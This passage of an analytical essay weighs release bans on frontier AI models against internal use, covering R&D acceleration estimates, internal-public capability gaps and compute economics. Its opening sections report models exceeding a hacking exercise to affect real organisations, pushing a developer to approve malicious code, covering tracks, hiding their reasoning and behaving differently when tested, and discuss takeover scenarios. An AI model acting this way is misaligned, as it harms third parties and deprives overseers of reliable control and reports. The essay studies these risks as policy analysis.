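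The UK government's AI Security Institute saw similar behaviour from Mythos 5 after deliberately giving it internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Glasswing partners already had Mythos 5 by the time the institute published its findings, so this is evidence about a model under selective access more than about a purely internal one.

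Anthropic has explained its own incidents in different ways. According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticisms Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that the configuration error was the cause, not misaligned goals, and later walked this back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

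The configuration error partly excuses the models' behavior, because the models had been told in their instructions that everything they could reach was simulated. That excuse does not apply to the nine British runs, where the internet access was deliberate. Even so, Anthropic describes a model breaking rules to finish a task, which is very different from a lasting plan to escape or take power.

The models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that released models have, which is standard for such evaluations. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told journalists in September that models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that the evaluations companies publish may not reflect how they have used the models. Stix and colleagues suggest this is because companies have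 weaker customer and reputational incentives to make a model reliable when outsiders never see it. If so, a company that expects a long delay before release may also be slower to build the cyber safeguards.

When OpenAI disclosed another escape in September, it paused training for the second time in three months rather than rely on delaying release, according to Gioino.

### Why a check at release may come too late

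*Beware delaying public deployment* describes AI development as a loop. A company deploys a model internally, where it does AI research by itself and develops a more capable successor, which the company then releases. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does so at that point. Otherwise, the company uses it for the next round of research.

The post favors a check before the internal model has shaped its successor's aims, rather than at release, when the catastrophe in this account happens. A model that had taken over most of the research would write the training code and run many of the tests. Stix and colleagues note that, without firm limits, internal systems might even have permission to change their successors' training and oversight.

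The post's example is AI 2027, a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project in which a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December 2027, Agent-5 is superintelligent, and company and government leaders defer to it. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. A safety check in 2029 would have achieved nothing, because the people in charge of it would have been taking Agent-5's advice for over a year. The scenario illustrates the proposed order of events, but it is not evidence that events would go that way, and it comes from the same group as the post.

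The argument holds only if the internal model is misaligned without anyone noticing and does its research with little effective supervision. The second condition has become more likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low (see "How unreleased models speed up the building of the next ones").

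The model must also be able to pass its aims on to its successor, which is more doubtful. Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the aims they want, and a misaligned model might have the same trouble. But if it failed, the successor might still be misaligned in a different way.

The post proposes that when a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, companies should release it to the public before using it for that research, which reverses the usual order. The post grants that internal use can help a company judge whether a model is aligned, but favors trying the model on lower-stakes work first.

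### Whether a strict release gate would still help

A model needs more capability to do catastrophic harm from inside a company than after wide release. A released model can have millions of users and connections to businesses everywhere, while an internal one must first get past the company's monitoring and then find money, hardware and helpers outside. Some models would therefore be dangerous if released but containable if kept inside, and a restriction that always blocked their release would prevent a disaster. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts the point about capability and agrees that such a restriction could work in theory, but argues that success is highly unlikely in practice, because a model able to take over after release would probably be better than humans at most things and far better at some.

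One reason it gives is that such a model might appear safe in tests, and some evidence supports this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment test results. According to XenoSpectrum, the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face breach had tried to cover their tracks. None of this establishes that a model has hidden a long-term plan, so the reply still extrapolates from small deceptions to a very large one.

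The reply is also a problem for the post's own position. If a model can fool a test before release, it can probably fool the same test before internal use. Moving the test earlier would help only if it caught models while they were too weak to deceive anyone. Otherwise, the argument supports limits that do not depend on test results, such as a fixed waiting period or slower training.

The post also predicts strong pressure to release, from both people and the model. Pressure from people requires little assumption, because companies compete, a superhuman model would be extremely useful, and employees told Mills they fear that executives will choose profits over safety. But companies do not always give in to it. Anthropic held Mythos back for months to its own disadvantage, and OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The claim that the model would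 outmanoeuvre its opponents in a political struggle over release rests almost entirely on assumption, because it presupposes the superhuman skill that the gate is supposed to guard against.

The remaining reply is that someone may steal the model anyway, or it may escape and run on computers outside the company's control. The incidents of 2026 make this only somewhat more credible, because reaching the internet from a test environment is much easier than copying a model's weights out unnoticed and finding enough hardware to run them.

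All of these replies grow stronger as models become more capable. For a model slightly better than today's best, strict limits on deployment would probably work for a while and could prevent real harm. But the developer could still use the model internally to work on its successor, so a government that accepts this objection could still have reason to limit internal use.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

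Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed public assessment of misalignment in unreleased models. It covers models up to 15 July, when the company's most capable model was Model 2, which was unreleased and slightly better overall than Mythos 5. In the report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (see the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

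Anthropic's report partly supports the first premise. The company judges that the kinds of misalignment it knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside use than through internal use, which a release limit does not restrict. This comparison does not cover deliberate misuse, a risk that grows with release.

The report also considers severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to detect. Anthropic thinks this is "very unlikely", but that if it did exist, the company's precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

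METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this reasoning in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

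The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says that the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed when the company reviewed it.

These findings weaken the first premise for the models of mid-2026, which were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe from inside the company, but strengthen it for later models. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as the company trains stronger models, unless its safeguards and alignment methods also improve. Restricting release without restricting training does not directly slow that rise.

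Anthropic's report describes its process for reviewing models before internal deployment. But Calvin complains that the company's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### The proposal to keep the strongest models internal

Mills reported that by November, some people at Anthropic, OpenAI and in the wider research community were debating whether to make the release limit permanent and reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might still get some of the benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Others in the debate wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources and did not report how many favoured each option.

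A company can benefit greatly from a model it never sells. For example, an unreleased research version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Keeping the model inside the company would also stop outsiders from misusing it directly.

But Mills's sources gave as a reason for withholding these models that they had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that reason applies equally to internal use. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes concealed their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

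"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, the spokesperson said, but did not commit to any particular limit on internal use.

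## How unreleased models speed up the building of the next ones

An AI company can use its best model to help develop a successor months before releasing that model to customers. This is the second premise of the argument against release limits. In the autumn of 2026, after an unusually close look from inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. If so, the same delay in release now leaves the public about twice as far behind. Whether the delay also speeds up research is much harder to show.

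### The loop and what slows it

Models improve largely through many small changes, such as faster training code, cleaner data or better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. A researcher has an idea, writes code to try it, runs a small experiment, reads the result and adds whatever worked to the next big training run. A model inside the company can now do part of every step: writing the code, launching the experiments, analysing the results and proposing what to try next. A large model can also teach smaller ones through distillation. If each new model does this work better than the last, the next one takes less time to build.

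Anthropic regularly tests one step of this work by having each new model try to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic can't necessarily train models 52 times as fast, since its engineers have presumably already tuned the code for their real training runs, leaving less to gain. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

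Chips are the most obvious limit on the loop. Testing each idea takes chips, and a company does not get more of them because its models write code faster. Running the agents takes chips too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum writer dprkay (2026) reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher there at the 90th percentile of AI use was using $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable.

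Experiments also take time, because some improvements can be confirmed only in a very large run. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. People also still decide which ideas to test on scarce chips and whether to believe the results. A researcher who spends half the week writing code would only double their output if coding became instant, unless they found a way to do more of the job through code.

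Informed people disagree widely about how much these limits matter. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated in the spring that making researchers four times as productive would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times. Anthropic thought that even doubling the pace would take something like a fortyfold gain. A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose that, with chips held fixed,

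pace multiplier = (labour multiplier)^a

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much research labour matters. Greenblatt's figures imply an *a* of about 0.40, and Anthropic's about 0.19. On Anthropic's figure, the loop would stay weak for a long time even with very good AI researchers.

### Why productivity figures settle little

The best-known figure is that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

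Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa found that if a line of code is as good as it used to be, coding agents alone more than double that output under every standard economic model. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because AI can easily produce long code.

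Surveys give lower and vaguer numbers. When METR (2026) asked people in the spring how AI tools had changed their work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because people using AI tools take on tasks that were not worth doing before. Respondents estimated the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these estimates.

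Anthropic's own staff were more enthusiastic, and guessed that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI if its technical employees could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it.

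In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is little to base such a forecast on. The share is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research, because Claude may have started with the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over.

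### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to ask how fast the models themselves are improving. METR had a small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. On 5 November, METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

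Their main measure was Anthropic's capability index, AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines many benchmarks into one score, so researchers can compare models from different years even after the older tests have become too easy. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

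The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable choices gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged the figure to be "around twice", and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

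A one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos probably accounts for some of the measured acceleration, but not all of it. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the unreleased models that METR plotted are not, and adding the newest internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old pace. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, still thinks there was a jump, but finds that the data then fit a slope about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old one. On this reading, the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

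METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and a third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The 80% is the least certain number in the assessment and the most important one for the argument about release, because hiring can speed up a company without creating a feedback loop in which its models help build the next ones.

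If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Under the formula above, that requires about a fourfold gain in labour productivity on Greenblatt's figures and about an eighteenfold gain on Anthropic's. Nobody has reported a gain close to eighteenfold. METR's guess therefore suggests either that labour matters more than Anthropic assumed in the spring, or that AI helps in ways the formula leaves out, such as making better use of the chips.

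METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The public has to take METR's word for that finding, because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, along with its forecasts and its estimates of algorithmic progress. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a respectable reason, since publishing the methods would speed up the race that worries METR.

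METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to the company's models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

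Small differences in these estimates can matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a warning threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Neither side can measure the pace precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so if a rule depends on that difference, whoever writes the estimate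 decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

The other new measurement, from OpenAI, looks much more dramatic. The company's chief scientist published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has never seen. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. A perplexity of three means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among three equally likely continuations. Lower is better on both scales.

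In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's tests of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same sample of the company's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity over time, and the bend between them came in February 2026. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it.

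But OpenAI's models are not getting better seven times as fast, because loss covers only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

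Broader measures of capability show no matching bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers, which could hide the gain.

The bend could also be explained without AIs doing research. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human work and then used computing power it already had. The slow years beforehand also inflate the ratio of seven. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely right, but argues that METR should have treated it as the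 default. That seems fair, and it makes the OpenAI data much weaker evidence for the loop than METR's work at Anthropic.

### How far behind a delay leaves the public

If a company improves its models at a steady rate and releases each one after the same delay, the internal-public gap in capability is

gap = rate of progress × release delay

Anthropic's earlier rate was about 15.5 AECI points a year, according to its figures from the spring. METR's chart implies nearly the same rate, since dprkay reads the new trend there as about 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives 15.3. A three-month delay leaves the public 3.9 points behind at 15.5 points a year, and 7.4 points behind at 1.9 times that rate. The table gives the gap for other delays and for the two ends of METR's confidence interval.

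| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Points per year | Gap after one month | Gap after three months | Gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace | 15.5 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 times | 23.3 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 1.9 times | 29.5 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 14.7 |
| 2.8 times | 43.4 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 21.7 |

Real models arrive in steps, so the gap jumps when staff get a new model and closes when customers get it. The formula still gives the average gap. If a company gains six points every three months and releases each model after one month, the gap is six points for a third of the time and zero otherwise. The average is two points, which equals one month of progress at this rate.

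Now let the rate rise as the internal models improve. The gap at any moment is the progress the company has made during the last stretch of the delay, or

gap(*t*) = *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *d*)

where *C* is the capability of the best internal model and *d* is the delay. Suppose that the rate starts at 15.5 points a year and doubles every year. With a fixed three-month delay, the gap is 3.6 points at the start, 7.1 a year later and 14.2 a year after that. A regulator who set the delay at three months and never touched it again would have quadrupled the gap in two years. The growth rate here is only an illustration, since METR's data cannot show whether the pace will keep rising.

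In arguing that companies should do research only with models they have released, Brinton used METR's chart to measure the gap at Anthropic. From late February, when most employees could use an early Mythos, to late September, when they got a version that METR calls Model 4, the internal models led the public ones by about 5 points on average. Including the period in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable raises the average to 5.4, and another way of counting lowers it to 4.5.

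Five points is about two months of progress at the new rate and nearly four at the old one. The true lead may have been longer, because the chart dates each internal model from the day most staff could use it, and a smaller team may have had it earlier.

The two averages also allow a rough estimate of the June order's effect. Fable was unavailable for nineteen days of a period of about seven months, so to raise the average for the whole period from 5 to 5.4, the withdrawal must have widened the gap by roughly four or five points while it lasted. This is about the most direct evidence available that a release limit widens the gap, though in this case the effect ended when Fable came back.

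Releasing models quickly does not completely close the gap between internal and public models. dprkay notes that two of the internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones, and suggests that each pair shares a base model. The internal versions were still ahead by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. Some gap is normal when a company keeps training after a release, and a limit on releases widens it.

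### Whether release limits speed up the research

In the formula for a rising rate, the delay changes what the public has but not how *C* grows. Staff can use the internal model for research whether or not the company also sells it. Accelerating research widens the gap, but the formula includes no effect in the other direction. *Beware delaying public deployment* is mainly about the harm that a wide gap can do, so its argument can still hold. A claim that holding models back accelerates AI research needs separate evidence.

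The timing of the acceleration does not support that claim. METR dates the start of the change at Anthropic to October 2025, about four months before most staff could use even an early version of Mythos and well before anyone restricted its release. dprkay expects a long delay between the arrival of a better model and its effect on research, and infers that if an AI model started the acceleration, it was probably Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released to the public. The bend in OpenAI's loss, whatever caused it, also came months before the government limited GPT-5.6.

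Claude Opus 4.7 is a small test of how quickly an unreleased model can affect the next one. Anthropic released it in April, after using Mythos internally for about seven weeks. By Anthropic's own measurement, it was about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error, while Mythos was nearly six points above. Most of the work on Opus 4.7 had probably happened before Mythos could help. Later Opus models improved much faster, which dprkay attributes partly to distillation from Mythos. If seven weeks was too short to have a clear effect, the nineteen days of export controls in June could hardly have had one.

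A good test would compare how fast the same company does research when it releases models promptly and when it releases them late, with its chips, staff and methods roughly equal. Nobody has published such a comparison, and 2026 would be a poor year for one because Anthropic was also hiring, changing its methods and training a larger class of model. If a release limit speeds up research, it most likely does so indirectly, by freeing computing power that the company would otherwise have used to serve customers.

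## What a release ban does to computing power, income and rivals

A company that cannot release its best model has spare chips that it would have used to run that model for customers. If it moves them to research, the ban speeds up work it was not meant to affect. But the company also loses sales that would have helped pay for next year's chips. Early in a ban, the spare chips probably matter more than the lost income, because the company has already contracted for them and the lost income takes longer to affect its training budget. Neither effect looks large for a ban of a few weeks on a single model. Competitors lose a model to copy but may gain customers.

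### The share of computing power that serves customers

The more of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, the more chips a release ban can free. Companies seldom publish how they divide computing power between customers and research, so the best figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024. A separate Epoch AI breakdown puts OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at $5 billion, nearly three quarters of that total. Anthropic spent the same total amount in 2025, mostly on research and training.

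A rough estimate from Epoch's figures is that serving customers used 40–50% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Running Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft used about 10% of Anthropic's computing power and brought in 20–25% of the revenue from running its models. The estimate assumes that the remaining revenue required computing power in the same proportion.

The share may well have risen since. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, or about 66 cents for each dollar it spent on cloud computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended stock-market filing, which puts revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies, calculates that this was $1.72 for each dollar of computing and infrastructure. A larger customer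 share would explain some of the change, but so would higher prices or cheaper ways of running the models. Sacra cautions that the cost figure covers more than serving customers.

A company could not move all the computing power that serves customers to research. Epoch points out that when a cloud partner runs the model for its own customers, the developer may not control the chips and so may be unable to reassign them. The company could probably reassign the other chips more easily. Chips in scattered data centers might be hard to combine into one large training run, but final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Epoch found that the share was also small at two Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Companies use the rest for other research, much of which can run on small groups of chips. Reinforcement learning also consists largely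 of running a model, as answering customers does.

The company could instead use the chips to sell more of its older models, though. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), companies could not get enough computing power to meet demand in April, even with record spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than supply. While the shortage lasts, a company under a ban will have paying customers for nearly every chip it does not need for research. It would still move some chips to research, because an older model earns less than its best one would have, but perhaps not many.

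### When extra chips outweigh lost income

Suppose a company uses 60 units of computing power to serve customers and 40 for research. A government then bans the release of the company's new model, and the company moves 20 units from customers to research, which now has 60.

Next year's total computing power depends on money. Suppose it would triple to 300 units without the ban, but lost sales and nervous investors would hold it to 200 with the ban. Tripling is realistic, since OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Research would get 120 units either way, as 40% of 300 without the ban or 60% of 200 with it.

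The company still does more research over the two years than it would have done without a ban, because it had 20 extra units in the first year. If each model helps to build the next, research done a year earlier is also worth more. But if the government lifts the ban after the first year and the company moves the chips back to serving customers, research gets 40% of the smaller total, or 80 units, and the company does less research over the two years than it would have done without a ban.

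| Case (illustrative) | Research this year | Total next year | Research next year | Research over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 40 | 300 | 120 | 160 |
| Ban lasts, and growth slows | 60 | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Ban lasts, but investors make up the lost income | 60 | 300 | 180 | 240 |
| Ban ends after a year, but growth has slowed | 60 | 200 | 80 | 140 |
| Older models keep most of the customers and chips | 46 | 270 | 124 | 170 |

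In the last case, the company moves only a tenth of the customer share to research, because older models can use the rest, and it loses only a tenth of next year's chips. Because the company can still sell older models, the ban frees few chips and costs little money, so research continues at nearly the same rate as before.

More generally, if research starts with a share *r* of the chips, customers have a share *c*, and the company moves a fraction *m* of the customer share, then a lasting ban increases next year's research when

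total with the ban ÷ total without the ban > *r* ÷ (*r* + *mc*)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds, so the ban reduces next year's research only if the company loses more than a third of the chips it would otherwise have had. A company with OpenAI's 2024 split, roughly 75 units for research and 25 for customers, would gain much less. Moving a third of the customer share to research would raise research from 75 units to about 83, and losing about a tenth of next year's chips would cancel that gain. But a company that uses so little of its computing power for customers probably gets much of its money from investors, so a ban on sales might not reduce its chips by a tenth.

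These units measure computing power and not the pace of research, which would usually rise by less than the number of chips.

### Whether lost sales would slow training

In 2025 Anthropic spent more on cloud computing than it earned, so investors and suppliers were paying for much of its growth. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was well above its computing and infrastructure costs. Sacra puts the company's operating cash flow for the first nine months of the year at $6.6 billion, compared with minus $2 billion a year earlier. A long ban on sales would therefore slow Anthropic's training more now than it would have a year ago.

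Even so, current sales don't pay for the largest plans. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), a case study of Anthropic, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The biggest companies were planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. They can do this because investors and suppliers expect much larger sales later.

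The damage from a ban depends largely on what investors think it means for future models. If they expect the government to lift the ban within weeks, they have little reason to pay less for the company's shares. But if they conclude that the government may keep each new model off the market just as it becomes valuable, they might stop funding larger data centers long before the company runs out of money.

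Contracts also delay the effect. Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, according to Rijo, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Much of this computing power will presumably arrive even if the company can't sell its newest model, so it would have spare chips in the first months of a ban. Later it would have to pay for them, and only rapidly growing sales could cover commitments that large.

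Short-term rentals are easier to cut. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter, about half of its computing and infrastructure costs, and could probably drop much of it soon after its income fell. But Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies, which could rent the same chips to somebody else. There are many other users, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a ban applied to only one company, some of the computing power it gave up could go to a competitor's research.

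A company also loses more sales when the ban applies only to it, because customers who want the best available model can switch to a competitor. If the government held back every developer's new models at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, at least within the country, and the older models would keep more of their value.

### What happened to Anthropic's income in 2026

The nineteen-day withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June was a small test of these effects. Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for only three days when the order came, so it can't have had many chips serving the model or much established income from it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the order did not delay development.

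The whole second quarter is more informative because the public could use a Mythos-class model for only three days of it, while Fable was on sale. Rijo reports that Anthropic still made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter. In the third quarter, with Fable on sale throughout, it made an operating loss of $567 million.

The second quarter shows that a fast-growing company can go about three months without selling its strongest model to the public, though not that withholding the model is profitable. Selected partners still had access to Mythos during the quarter, and Anthropic attributed the fall in its profit margin mainly to the $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Anthropic also had less capable models to sell, including Claude Opus 4.7, and could improve such models by distillation from Mythos. A company can therefore earn money indirectly from a banned model, unless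 the ban also covers weaker models trained on its outputs.

The $5 billion also suggests that Anthropic badly wanted chips. A company that pays extra for short-term computing could easily use any chips that a ban freed. This supports the worry that a ban would move chips to research, although Anthropic might equally have used the computing it bought to serve customers.

Some of the damage may have come later. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that revenue was still rising, but more slowly. Lost trust after the June order could be one reason, but so could competition, a shortage of chips, or the difficulty of growing as fast from a larger base. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) describes warnings in the company's prospectus about lost revenue, disruption and harm to its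 reputation. Companies routinely list possible risks in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence that the June order caused such losses.

The short ban, which the government reversed, does not seem to have scared investors away, and it evidently did not prevent Anthropic from planning a very large share sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of computing at the third-quarter rate. Investors might have reacted differently if the order had still been in force in November.

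### What followers lose when a model stays private

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, so developers cannot use it to copy a model they cannot access. Their researchers also cannot use that model to write code or run experiments. Release can therefore bring very powerful AI sooner and shrink the leading company's advantage, as *Beware delaying public deployment* concedes. A release limit slows the race in this respect, or at least slows the developers who are behind.

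Anthropic argues that distillation and evasion of export controls on chips have let Chinese developers stay close behind American ones, and that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both. Anthropic would benefit commercially if competitors could not copy its models. Its estimate also combines the two measures, so it doesn't show what ending distillation alone would achieve. If Chinese progress depends mainly on smuggled chips, withholding American models would slow it very little.

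A company can also release a model and try to limit copying by blocking customers from using it for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. These blocks will miss some users, but they leave the model available for everything else.

If a release limit slows a leading company's rivals, the company could use its comfortable lead to stop and fix a safety problem or to move further ahead, but the limit does not push it toward the safer option.

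### Foreign and open-weight competitors

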